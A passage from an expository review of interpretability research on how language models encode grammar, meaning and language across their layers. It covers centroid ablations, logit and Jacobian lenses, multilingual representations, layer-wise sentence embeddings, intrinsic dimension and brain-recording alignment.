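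The researchers combined the hidden states of a sentence's last few tokens either by concatenation, which places the vectors end to end and preserves their order, or by averaging. They then compared two sets of sentences, say the originals and their twins, by their neighbours. If sentence 5 lies closest to sentence 80 among the originals, does twin 5 also lie close to twin 80? For each original, they looked up its nearest neighbour and found the rank of the corresponding pair among the twins, where 1 means nearest. They did the same in the other direction. With N sentences and average ranks r₁ and r₂, the score is

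**Similarity = 1 − (r₁ + r₂) / N**

Unrelated sets have average ranks of about N/2 and score 0. If there are 2,000 sentences and both average ranks are 300, the score is 0.7. The researchers preferred this measure to CKA because earlier studies had found that CKA gives only weak signals for such high-dimensional vectors.

### Grammar at every depth, meaning in the middle

With concatenated tokens, the similarity between originals and syntax twins is above 0.7 at every layer. Averaging the tokens discards their order and lowers the similarity, but it stays above 0.4. Removing the syntax centroids greatly reduces the similarity. Removing the centroid of a different, randomly chosen template usually reduces it less, but with concatenated tokens the effect is unexpectedly strong in the middle layers, and the researchers don't explain why.

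The similarity between paraphrases, by contrast, is low in the early layers, becomes high in the middle and clearly drops only at the last layer. It is higher when token representations are averaged, presumably because paraphrases put similar content in a different order. Removing the meaning centroids lowers this similarity most in the middle layers, and removing the centroids of unrelated sentences lowers it less. Similarity between the English sentences and their individual translations follows much the same curve.

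These results fit the usual view that meaning is concentrated in the middle layers better than the view that grammar comes first and meaning second, because the similarity in grammar persists through every layer. A high score in DeepSeek-V3's first layers may show little more than matching parts of speech, since twins have the same parts of speech in the same positions and a classifier can already read most of these from BERT's token embeddings. Part-of-speech templates can also hide differences in structure. "She opened the tin with a knife" and "She opened the tin with a dent" share a template, but "with a knife" describes the opening, while "with a dent" describes the tin. The researchers inspected examples from every template and found that most templates stuck to one structure.

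The part of each vector that lies along the syntax centroid is larger in the early layers, and the part along the meaning centroid is larger in the middle layers. Together they account for at most roughly 40% of the vector's squared length. The rest may include grammar and meaning that an average can't capture, as well as things unrelated to either.

A similar order appears during training. In Pythia-6.9b, an open model with published training snapshots, the syntax centroids accounted for up to about half of the squared length very early in training. The meaning centroids' share grew later, mainly in the middle layers.

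### What happens when one is removed

Removing meaning centroids from the originals and their twins hardly changes the similarity between them, and removing the centroids of random sentences has about the same small effect. Removing syntax centroids lowers the similarity between paraphrases, especially in the middle layers, and lowers it more than removing random syntax centroids does. Removing meaning centroids lowers the similarity between paraphrases much more.

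Acevedo and his colleagues suggest that the asymmetry arises because a sentence's grammatical structure doesn't depend on its topic, but its meaning depends partly on its structure. In "the dog chased the cat", the positions of the nouns relative to the verb show which animal did the chasing, so removing information about position can remove some of the meaning.

The study's two probes give a different picture. The syntax probe is a linear classifier that picks one of the 96 templates. The meaning probe compares a sentence with all the paraphrases and counts how often the right one is among the three most similar. Each figure is the best result from any layer:

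| Removed from the sentence | Syntax accuracy | Paraphrase recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Its meaning centroid | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Its syntax centroid | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| A random meaning centroid | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| A random syntax centroid | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Removing syntax made the right paraphrase slightly easier to find, even though it lowered the paraphrase similarity score. These results are compatible because the two tests measure different things. To find a paraphrase, a sentence only has to be closer to the right one than to nearly all the others. Since the researchers chose paraphrases with a different structure, grammar is little help in finding them and may bring the sentence closer to wrong candidates with a similar structure. Removing the grammar would prevent this. The similarity score instead depends on whether the originals are arranged relative to one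 another in the same way as the paraphrases are. An ablation can disturb that arrangement while bringing each sentence closer to its own paraphrase. The table also reports only the best layer, so it may not show damage at the others.

The fall from 0.85 to 0.10 is the most dramatic result in the table but probably the least informative. The researchers trained the syntax probe on the twins, which they also averaged to get the syntax centroids. A linear classifier recognises a template largely by how far a sentence points in that template's typical direction. The ablation sets almost exactly this quantity to zero for the correct template, so a large drop was nearly guaranteed. In two smaller models, Alibaba's Qwen2-7b and Google's Gemma3-12b, accuracy fell to 0.01, the level expected from guessing among 96 templates. Elazar's group trained a fresh probe after each removal to check whether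 any of the information remained. Without this step, we can't tell whether the template has gone from DeepSeek-V3's hidden states or is still there in a form that the old probe doesn't detect.

The results of removing meaning are better evidence. Removing a sentence's own meaning centroid lowered recall to 0.66, while removing another sentence's centroid lowered it only to 0.83. Neither changed accuracy on grammar. Both smaller models showed the same pattern.

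The depth at which paraphrase similarity peaked was less consistent across models. In Gemma3-12b, it peaked much earlier and then fell to its lowest point in the network, which did not happen in DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen2-7b. Protecting "the middle layers" of Gemma3-12b to preserve meaning might therefore protect the wrong ones. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports separate subspaces (sets of directions) for syntax and semantics throughout Pythia 410M. Its test compares each sentence with one paraphrase and 70 sentences that have the same grammatical template but different words. The paraphrase should be the nearest neighbour in the semantic subspace, and the test worked about equally well at all depths. A model can apparently separate grammar from meaning even in layers where meaning is far from its strongest.

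Acevedo and his co-authors measured the effects of their ablations on hidden states, but they did not alter hidden states while a model was generating text. We therefore don't know whether DeepSeek-V3 would write worse English or stray from the topic if it had to continue from an altered vector. The sentences were also limited to ten words, which leaves out most of what makes grammar and meaning hard.

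### English words between French and Chinese

The meaning centroid relies on the assumption that translations into different languages share something inside the model. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues had already examined this assumption in *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), using Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model. Llama 2's training text was 89.7% English and only 0.13% Chinese, but with two trillion tokens in total, that still included 2.6 billion tokens of Chinese.

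Each prompt contained four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by a fifth French word, such as "fleur", for the model to translate. The researchers applied the logit lens at every layer and compared the probabilities of the correct Chinese word and its English equivalent. They used only words that are a single token in both Chinese and English, so that they could read both probabilities directly. They also tested German, French and Russian, and two other tasks, repeating a word and filling in a missing one.

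In the 80-layer version, the translation runs had three phases:

| Layers | Relative depth | What the logit lens shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–40 | 0–50% | Nearly equal probabilities for all 32,000 tokens |
| 41–70 | 50–88% | Mostly the English word |
| 71–80 | 88–100% | Mostly the Chinese word |

When Llama 2 translates French into Chinese, its middle layers may represent a concept that belongs to no language but lies closer to the English word than to the Chinese one. Wendler's group preferred this explanation to the alternative, that the model translates the French into English, works in English and then translates the result into Chinese. The output step scores each token by multiplying the token's vector with the hidden state, so a concept slightly closer to the English word gives that word a higher score. The softmax function then magnifies the difference. A lead of 3 in the raw score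 makes one word about 20 times as probable as another, so a modest bias can make the model appear to work entirely in English.

They supported this reading by measuring how closely the hidden states align with the output token vectors, relative to how closely those vectors align with one another. The figure stayed at around 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%. Most of a middle-layer hidden state therefore points in directions that have little effect on the next word, and the logit lens can't show what those directions encode. They could encode a concept, but this measurement doesn't prove that they do.

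The English phase was weaker when the model only had to repeat a word. For Chinese, where every test word was a single token, the probability of the correct Chinese word rose as fast as that of the English one, or faster. Only 13% of the Russian test words were single tokens. The researchers suspect that the detour through English partly depends on whether the vocabulary has a token for the whole word.

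### Moving a concept into another sentence

The same group then used activation patching, which tests what information a model uses by copying a hidden state from one run into another and observing how the output changes. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave the 32-layer Llama 2 7B two translation prompts. The first asked it to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the second asked it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the hidden state at the last token of the first prompt into the same layer of the second.

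If they did this before layer 12, the model still produced the Chinese word for "lemon". Between layers 12 and 16, it produced "limone", the old concept in the new language. After about layer 16, it produced "libro", so both had changed. So at the last token, the output language was in place by around 38% of the way through the network, and the concept arrived at around 50%.

The gap between the two suggests that language and concept are separable, but Dumas and colleagues saw two possible explanations. In the first, the model represents a concept independently of language and only needs a way to express it in each output language. In the second, the French and German words for "book" have different representations tied to their languages, and the model needs a separate route for every pair of languages.

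To decide between them, the researchers averaged the hidden states for one concept across five prompts whose input words were in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. They put the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt, at the last token of the word to be translated, from a chosen layer onwards. If each representation were tied to its language, the model should be unable to translate the average. If the five share a concept, averaging should keep the shared part and weaken the rest.

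The averaged hidden state worked better than the hidden state from a single prompt. When the patch began anywhere in layers 0 to 15, Llama 2 gave the new concept in Chinese with high probability. Averaging several prompts with the same pair of languages did not produce this gain, so the benefit came from mixing languages and not just from reducing noise. Five other models showed the same improvement, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B, a model built to be multilingual. The models could also write sensible definitions of the averaged concepts.

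This is strong evidence that Llama 2 has and uses a shared representation of simple words across languages, rather than a separate one for each. It is weaker evidence about whether the shared representation is English, because averaging the five prompts would work just as well if Llama 2 turned every input word into its English equivalent. All five would then contain the same English concept.

The study also used easily translated words. Dumas and colleagues give the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, as an example of a concept they did not study. The order in which a model works out language and concept may also depend on the task. They note that a parallel study of factual recall found the opposite order.

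### How English is the shared part?

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) makes the most direct case that models work through English when writing in other languages. It used the logit lens on four models as they wrote open-ended sentences, to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared at an earlier layer. In Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. Aya had the lowest share and was trained on the widest range of languages. In Llama and Aya, nouns and verbs passed through English much more often than words such as "the" and "of".

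Schut and colleagues also tried steering, which adds a vector to the hidden states to push the output towards a topic. One such vector comes from subtracting the hidden state for "hate" from the one for "love". Vectors made from English text steered sentences in other languages better than vectors made from text in those languages. They took this as evidence that the models choose content words in an English-centred space. Steering goes beyond the logit lens because it changes what the model writes. But a model trained mostly on English may also represent English examples with less noise, so they would give a cleaner vector even if the concept itself isn't tied to any language.

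A model that has never seen English is a better test of whether the shared part needs English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small 12-layer models on five languages, with English making up 20% to 90% of the text. They trained another on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese. They examined the models with transcoders, separate networks that reproduce the output of a model's MLPs from a large set of simpler units called features. On their measure, a feature scores 1 if it is active equally often in every language and 0 if it is active in only one.

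The scores were low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. The model without English had the same curve, peaking at layers 5 and 6. Sharing in the middle layers therefore doesn't depend on English, although English may still influence its form when it dominates the training text. The researchers call the pattern an architectural property, which seems too strong, since their four-layer models did not have it. They could also replace one output language with another by changing a small set of features in the last layers, so those layers at least partly determine the output language.

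How much English researchers find also depends on their method. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied three methods to the same hidden states in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The ordinary logit lens found the most English. The tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer, mostly found the language of the task. So did a third method, which models the cluster of hidden states that each language forms and matches a new hidden state to the cluster it most resembles. In controlled translation tests, English was a stronger competitor in Llama 2 than in the more multilingual Aya-23 and Apertus.

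None of the three methods is neutral. The tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output, so it may hide a real intermediate step in English when the output is Chinese. Wendler's group had avoided it for this reason. A hidden state can also lie in the French cluster and still give a high score to an English word. Bayazit and colleagues had no independent way of knowing which language a model was "using", if any, so they could not determine which method was right. Still, their results make it hard to treat English words in the logit lens as direct evidence that a model is using English internally.

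The middle layers also encode which language a sentence is in. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) computed average vectors for Spanish, Portuguese and French from 400,000 European Parliament sentences. At layers 1, 8 and 16 of the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B, 98 to 99% of the sentences were closest to the average of their own language. They also trained a classifier to recognise about 200 languages. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.91 at layer 1 and never fell below 0.88.

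Martins and Dunn present this as a challenge to the idea of language-neutral middle layers, and it does rule out the strongest version, in which the original language disappears. But Harrasse's group found shared features in the middle of the same model. Both findings can be true if a hidden state contains a concept plus a marker of the language, as in Dumas and colleagues' first explanation. Because the residual stream carries earlier information forward, a classifier should also recognise French at layer 8 whether or not that layer uses the information. Martins and Dunn acknowledge that their results are compatible with language-neutral concepts, and they suggest describing layers as more or less language-specific instead of sorting them into two kinds.

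### The same program in Python and Java

Programming languages offer a cleaner test in one respect, because researchers can run two programs to check that they do the same thing. Yin, Gu and Shen (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, studied Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with programs in C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript. They replaced variable names with random strings and kept only the programs that still passed their tests. They then compared pairs of solutions to the same problem in different languages. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states over each program's tokens and measured the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is how closely they point in the same direction.

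Both kinds of similarity were at or near their highest in layers 8 to 15 of the 32-layer Llama and layers 31 to 43 of the 64-layer Qwen. The researchers also trained a linear probe to identify each token's role in the program's syntax tree, such as being part of a loop or a function definition. The probe's accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, fell to a minimum around layer 9 in Llama and layer 36 in Qwen, and rose again towards the output. The researchers call the layers with high similarity and low probe accuracy "concept layers".

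The dip in syntax gives this claim some support. The similarity scores alone could not provide that support, because they compare only programs that do the same thing. Comparing unrelated programs would be a useful control, like the random pairings in the DeepSeek study. The concept layers lie about 25 to 47% of the way through Llama and 48 to 67% of the way through Qwen, so their location in one model is a poor guide to their location in the other.

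Yin and colleagues tested for language-specific processing by switching off individual neurons, the units that make up a layer. They selected neurons that were strongly active and important to predictions in one programming language. Turning off 315 Go neurons in Llama reduced its success on Go problems from 34.8% to 4.3%, while its success on Python problems fell only from 46.3% to 44.5%. Turning off 315 random neurons left Go at 32.9%. The separation was less clear for other languages. Turning off the Python neurons also reduced success on JavaScript problems from 40.9% to 9.2%.

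They then used these neurons to choose which weight matrices to fine-tune. Training Llama on Python with LoRA raised its Python score from 36% to 42% on another benchmark, but lowered its Go score from 48% to 34%. Training only the matrices that contained Python neurons raised the Python score to 46% and lowered the Go score only to 38%. This reduced forgetting but did not prevent it, and they chose the matrices using neurons tied to one language, not the concept layers.

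## Sentence embeddings: why middle layers often beat the last

A sentence embedding is a single vector that represents a whole text and lies close to the vectors of similar texts. Programs use these embeddings to find documents on the same subject or group reviews by sentiment. Any language model can supply one, usually by averaging one layer's hidden states over the tokens or by keeping only the last token's hidden state, which in a decoder is the only one that can draw on the whole text. People have mostly used the last layer, assuming that the model's final representation is the best. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by scoring every layer.

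### Every layer on 32 tasks

The 32 tasks came from the public Massive Text Embedding Benchmark and included sorting texts into categories, grouping them by subject and ranking them by relevance. The models included decoders (Pythia and Llama 3), BERT, and Mamba, which has no attention and instead carries a running summary from token to token. On nearly every task, some earlier layer gave better embeddings than the last one. The best layer was often near the middle, and its average lead over the last layer ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points.

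The 16-point lead is a maximum, and the researchers identified the best layer by looking at the task scores. Even if the 24 layers of Pythia-410M were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the last would score highest only one time in 24. Luck could hardly produce a 16-point lead averaged over many tasks, but it could account for part of a 2-point lead. Choosing the layer without looking at the task scores is a fairer test. When the researchers did this with one of the measures described below, Pythia-410M's average score rose by 3%. In a conference talk on the paper, Skean and colleagues reported a gain of 5 to 10% for another such rule. They recommended testing layers at 20 to 70% of the depth, which is half the network, so "middle" is a loose description.

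### Entropy, curvature and typing errors

To explain the pattern, the researchers compared several measures of how a layer arranges its hidden states. The central one, matrix-based entropy, measures how evenly the hidden states spread over different directions. Write them into a matrix Z, one row per token, and compute the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ. Each eigenvalue is the amount of squared length along one direction, and dividing by their sum turns them into shares p₁, p₂ and so on. The paper defines a family of entropies on these shares and mostly uses the Shannon version:

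**S = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ**

If two directions have shares of 0.5 each, the entropy is 1 bit. If the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of directions, which is 2 in the first case and 1.38 in the second.

An older measure, effective rank, applies the same formula to the square roots of the eigenvalues. In the second case the shares become 0.75 and 0.25, and the effective rank is 1.75. According to one of the paper's theorems, the effective rank can never exceed the number derived from the entropy, but here 1.75 exceeds 1.38. Squaring makes unequal shares more unequal, so the theorem should say that the effective rank is never smaller than that number. The paper's experiments don't depend on the theorem.

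Skean and colleagues computed the entropy in two ways. Prompt entropy compares the tokens within one text. Dataset entropy first averages each text into one vector and then compares the texts.

Curvature depends on token order. If you draw a path from each token's vector to the next, curvature is the average angle between consecutive steps. It is zero if the path is straight and 90 degrees if the path turns at a right angle at every token. The researchers associate sharp turns with local detail and smooth paths with wider context.

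The remaining three measures, InfoNCE, LiDAR and DiME, test in different ways whether hidden states stay similar when the text is corrupted. The researchers made two corrupted copies of each prompt by splitting words, changing characters at random and replacing letters with their neighbours on the keyboard. They then checked whether the hidden states of the two copies were closer to each other than to those of other prompts' copies. Unlike entropy and curvature, these measures include a standard for which texts should count as the same. But a layer can score well just by recovering the original words from the typos, which is much easier than recognising a paraphrase.

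Across the layers of Pythia-410M, all of these measures were strongly related to task performance. The relationship was strongest for DiME, and curvature and InfoNCE also stood out. It was measured by distance correlation, which ranges from 0 for unrelated quantities to 1 and does not distinguish positive from negative relationships. This evidence is weaker than it looks because neighbouring layers of one model are far from independent. Any quantity that changes smoothly across the layers and reverses direction in the middle will correlate with a task score that does the same.

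Entropy, which measures how widely a layer's hidden states spread, isn't consistently linked to better or worse performance either. According to the talk, low prompt entropy goes with good performance in decoders, and the rule that gained 5 to 10% picks the layer where it is lowest. The paper's theory, however, associates high dataset entropy with more robust representations. Other researchers fine-tuned two versions of Llama 3 to produce embeddings. Both became better at ignoring typing errors, but one had higher prompt entropy than the original and the other had lower. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) instead selects layers with high entropy in the second half of the network. It uses them for speculative decoding, in which a fast program drafts several tokens for a large model to check. In Llama 3.1 8B, entropy peaks at around layer 27 of 32. Whether a wide spread is good therefore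 depends on the task.

Skean and colleagues suggest that middle layers do well because they compress, discarding noise and keeping what matters, but this can't be the general explanation. Prompt entropy does dip in the middle of Pythia. The dip deepens over training and in larger models, and repeating words in the text lowers the entropy further. However, BERT's entropy stays high throughout, and its middle layers also beat its last.

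### A peak in dimension

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, found what looks like the opposite of compression when they measured intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which hidden states vary locally. A sheet of paper rolled into a tube occupies three dimensions, but its intrinsic dimension is two.

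To estimate it, one can look at how quickly a point gains neighbours as the search radius grows. Doubling the radius takes in twice as many points on a line, four times as many on a plane and 2^d times as many in d dimensions. So to take in twice as many points, the radius has to grow by a factor of about 2^(1/d), which is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a plane and 1.07 in ten dimensions. For each text, the method takes the ratio μ between the distance to its 2k-th nearest neighbour and the distance to its k-th. It then finds the d that makes all the observed ratios most probable. For k = 1 and N texts, the solution is

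**d = N / Σ ln μᵢ**

The individual ratios vary widely, and the formula accounts for this. If k is too small, the estimate mostly reflects noise, and if k is too large, the curvature of the surface distorts the estimate. Cheng and colleagues therefore tried a range of values and picked one where the estimate was stable.

They used five decoders with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, each with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. They took 20-word snippets from books, Wikipedia and a mixed collection, and represented each snippet by the hidden state of its last token. The intrinsic dimension was only in the tens. In four models it had a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, or from about 20% to 60% of the depth. In the fifth, OPT-6.7B, the peak was between layers 17 and 23. All five had a second, usually lower peak near the end.

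Untrained models had no peak, and in Pythia the peak grew during training. When the researchers shuffled the words of the texts, the dimension stayed low at every layer. The peak therefore depends on something the model has learned about ordinary text. Shuffling destroys both grammar and meaning, so this test can't show which of them matters.

Probes did poorly on syntactic and semantic tasks before the peak and fairly well from about the peak onwards. Classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments also began to work at the peak. The input's own arrangement was lost by then. In the kind of rank comparison behind the DeepSeek-V3 similarity score, snippets that were nearest neighbours at the peak had been far apart at the first layer. Peak layers of different models, however, arranged the snippets in similar ways.

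Skean's group found a dip in prompt entropy in the middle of Pythia, where Cheng's group found a peak in intrinsic dimension, but both can be right. Prompt entropy compares tokens within one text, while Cheng's estimate compares thousands of texts. The measures also count directions differently. Suppose hidden states vary independently in ten directions, and one direction has 90% of the squared length while the other nine share the rest equally. The entropy is about 0.79 bits, the same as for about 1.7 equally used directions. The intrinsic dimension can still be ten, because it depends on the number of directions in which nearby points differ and much less on how far the data extend along each. A model could put most of the length into one direction and still make many fine distinctions in the others.

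Researchers have also disagreed about where in this curve meaning appears. Valeriani and colleagues (2023) found an early peak followed by a valley in transformers for images and proteins, and took a preliminary look at one language model. They placed semantic processing in the valley, while Cheng and colleagues say it begins in the layers around the peak.

Their use of the last token weakens this conclusion, because at the first layers its hidden state contains little besides the token itself. Attention takes several layers to bring in the other words. A probe on the last token may therefore fail at layer 3 even if the model already represents the snippet's grammar at other positions. The peak might mark the depth at which context has reached the last token, rather than the depth at which abstract processing starts. A probe that reads all token positions would help separate the two.

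A single curve for all words also hides differences between parts of speech. Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026), in *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, estimated the dimension separately for each part of speech in two decoders and two encoders (models like BERT). The dimension rose and fell in earlier layers for words such as "the" and "of" than for nouns and verbs. In the encoders, a classifier recognised a word's grammatical role best at the layers where the dimension was lowest. This task differs from Cheng's, but the result means that high dimension isn't a general sign of good linguistic information.

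### Brain recordings

Middle layers also best predict human brain activity. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, tested whether intrinsic dimension explains this. They used fMRI, which measures blood flow in small volumes of the brain, to record three people listening to 20 hours of podcast stories. They gave the same stories to language models and, for each layer, trained a linear map from the hidden states to the signal in each volume.

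Layers with a higher intrinsic dimension predicted the recordings better. The correlation across layers was between 0.85 and 0.96 in three sizes of OPT and 0.90 in Pythia-6.9B. In OPT-1.3B, layer 17 of 24 predicted the recordings best. From that layer on, the tuned lens's next-token predictions rapidly became more accurate. The researchers concluded that a model first builds a rich representation of the text and then narrows it to predict the next token. In Pythia, the transition was more gradual.

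These correlations have the same weakness as Skean's, since both curves rise and fall with depth. The results from training are stronger. In Pythia-6.9B, the layer with the highest dimension moved during training before settling at layer 13, where the brain predictions were also best. It would not have moved if the peak were a fixed effect of layer position. The correlation also depends on the measure used. The participation ratio (1/Σpᵢ²), which belongs to the same family as matrix-based entropy, correlated well with brain prediction in OPT, but the correlation was −0.05 in Pythia-6.9B.

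*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 brain-imaging studies, including this one, and concludes that they support a middle-layer advantage. This evidence is useful because no linguist chose the labels, and it suggests that the advantage isn't peculiar to one benchmark. But a linear map, like a probe, can use anything that improves the match, such as sentence rhythm or topic. The review cites work by Merlin and Toneva in which some of the match remained after they controlled for word-level information and next-word prediction, so those two can't explain all of it.

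It also cites a result from Lin and colleagues, who compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and vector size. Once they took vector size into account, the apparent advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. All layers of one model have vectors of the same size, so this doesn't directly undermine the comparison between layers. But it raises the possibility that a linear map predicts better from hidden states that vary in more independent ways, whatever those states represent. Cheng and Antonello themselves warn that similarity between a model and the brain is weak evidence about mechanisms.

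### Is the middle good, or the last layer bad?

All these comparisons show that middle layers are useful, but not that they capture meaning. A decoder's last layer is trained to help predict the next token, and a vector that is good for this can be a poor summary of the text. At the last layer, "Rome is the capital of" and "Tuscany is a region of" should have similar vectors because "Italy" is a likely next word for both, while two glowing reviews that break off before different words should have different vectors. Vallisa and colleagues likewise describe a decoder's last layer as encoding the upcoming token rather than the current one.

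If the training goal makes the last layer worse, models with other goals should not show the same pattern. Skean and colleagues tested this with image models. AIM, a transformer that predicts the next patch of an image, classified images most accurately using its middle layers. In the other models, including ones trained to classify labelled images, match images with text or restore hidden patches, accuracy rose all the way to the last layer. The researchers concluded that the training goal matters more than whether the data are text or images.

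AIMv2, which predicts pieces of both images and text, had a dip in entropy in its middle layers, but those layers had no advantage in accuracy. This is further evidence against compression as the explanation for the advantage in other models. BERT's middle layers do beat its last layer, although it is trained to fill in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. But a layer that has to predict a particular hidden word may also lose information about the rest of the text, so BERT fits the broader idea that late layers specialise in the training task.

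This account explains why embeddings get worse at the end, but not why middle layers also beat early ones. A gradual accumulation of context could explain that. Each layer of attention brings more context into each hidden state, so embeddings should improve until preparation for the output starts to displace that context. DeepSeek-V3 partly fits this description, since the similarity between its embeddings of paraphrases clearly drops only at the last layer. If so, the best layer is where the gradual gain from context balances the gradual loss from preparing the output, and no block of layers has to specialize in meaning. The location of that layer would depend on the model, the task and how the tokens are combined.

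Cheng and colleagues suggest that their results have implications for choosing which layers to fine-tune, but they kept the models' weights fixed, so they did not test this.

### Does the model know more than its answers show?

Researchers have also looked for the layer whose hidden states best show whether a model knows an answer. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) trained linear probes on hidden states from before the model began to answer, to separate questions it knew from those it never got right in eight attempts. The score was the probability that a probe ranked a random known question above a random unknown one, so 0.5 means guessing. It peaked at 0.953 at layer 16 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and at 0.890 at layer 39 of 60 in Gemma 4 31B. The scores levelled off past the middle, so the exact layer of the peak means little.

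Such a probe may be detecting hard questions rather than the model's knowledge. Here, question length and the subject's popularity predicted the outcome poorly, which counts against this explanation. But *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about 3 points over information about the prompt, such as the question's category. The first study compared only the two extremes and left out questions that a model sometimes gets right, which should be harder to classify.

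Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, compared hidden states with the model's own answers. They took the average hidden state for correct answers to 50 questions and subtracted the average for wrong ones. They then scored each candidate answer to a new question by how far its hidden state pointed in the resulting direction. In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the best layer was at roughly 60 to 70% of the depth. But they tested only layers from about 60% onwards, so this doesn't show that the middle is worse.

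Whether the direction seems to reveal extra knowledge depends on how researchers question the model. The researchers tested 12 models on three benchmarks of factual and scientific knowledge. In 34 of the 36 combinations, the direction identified the right answer more often than comparing the probabilities of the answer texts did. But when the model could answer by letter, as in an ordinary multiple-choice test, the best version of the letter method beat the direction in all 36, by 3.4 to 26.0 points. The researchers concluded that on these benchmarks the direction mostly reads out the model's own decision.

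The exception was TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. There the direction beat the models' answers in 11 of 12 cases, by up to 41.3 points. A direction computed without the questions, from the answers alone, was 96% as accurate as the original. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from hidden states that encode whether a statement is true in itself, even when the model's choice doesn't reflect it. The outputs of larger models match this information more closely, and in Qwen2.5-14B the advantage had disappeared.

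## Claude: concepts the model could put into words

A probe can find information that a model never uses, and the logit lens often produces nonsense in early layers. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published a method for finding concepts that a model can both put into words and use, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They applied it to Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, and concluded that the middle layers hold a small, changing set of concepts that the model can report and reason with, while most of its processing goes on outside this set. The title refers to global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain makes a little of its information available to many specialised processes at once, and that we are conscious of this information.

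The claim about Claude is narrower than the claim that middle layers handle meaning. Some results count against the broader claim, because Claude could still do many tasks that depend on meaning after the researchers removed these concepts.

### From a small change to a list of words

Gurnee and colleagues call their method the Jacobian lens. If we add a very small vector δ to the hidden state at layer l and position t, the remaining layers carry the change forward, and attention also carries it to later positions. The final hidden state at position t′ then changes by about D·δ, where D is a table of numbers called the Jacobian matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th number of the final hidden state per unit of change in the j-th number of the hidden state at layer l.

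D differs from prompt to prompt, because the effect of a change depends on the rest of the text. To find the general tendency, the researchers averaged D over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, over all starting positions t and over all positions t′ from t onwards:

**J(l) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)**

This gives one fixed matrix per layer. To read a hidden state h, one multiplies it by this matrix and applies the model's own output step:

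**Lens(h) = softmax(W · Norm(J(l) · h))**

W is the output matrix. The result ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the hidden state inclines the model to output it, now or later in the text.

The logit lens is the same formula without J(l). Suppose hidden states have only two numbers, the output step uses the first as the score for "Mars" and the second as the score for "red", and a late layer swaps the two. A middle-layer hidden state of (1, 5) then becomes (5, 1). The logit lens applies the output step directly to (1, 5) and ranks "red" first, while the Jacobian lens accounts for the swap and ranks "Mars" first.

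The tuned lens, which learns to match the model's final prediction, tends to give the answer too soon. One of the team's prompts requires Claude to work out that a planet is Mars and then give its colour. The Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The tuned lens shows "red" from 38% of the depth onwards, and the logit lens gives only fragments of words before 58%. On all six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step, the Jacobian lens found the step most reliably, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. Through most of the network, the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. The researchers consider this a strength, since they wanted to see what comes before the answer.

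The paper's layer labels give depth as a percentage, so "L38" means 38% of the way through the network, not the 38th layer. The team sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and renumbered them from 0 to 100.

### Steps on the way to an answer

The method also gives each token a direction at each layer, called its lens vector, which is the token's row in the matrix W·J(l). The researchers used these vectors to change hidden states as well as read them. They gave Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens showed it in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the hidden states and left the rest unchanged, Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6.

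On 50 two-step prompts of this kind, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer directly, by a median of about 17% of the depth. This suggests that the swaps don't work just because the "spider" vector contains some of the vector for "8", since both kinds of swap should then work at the same depth.

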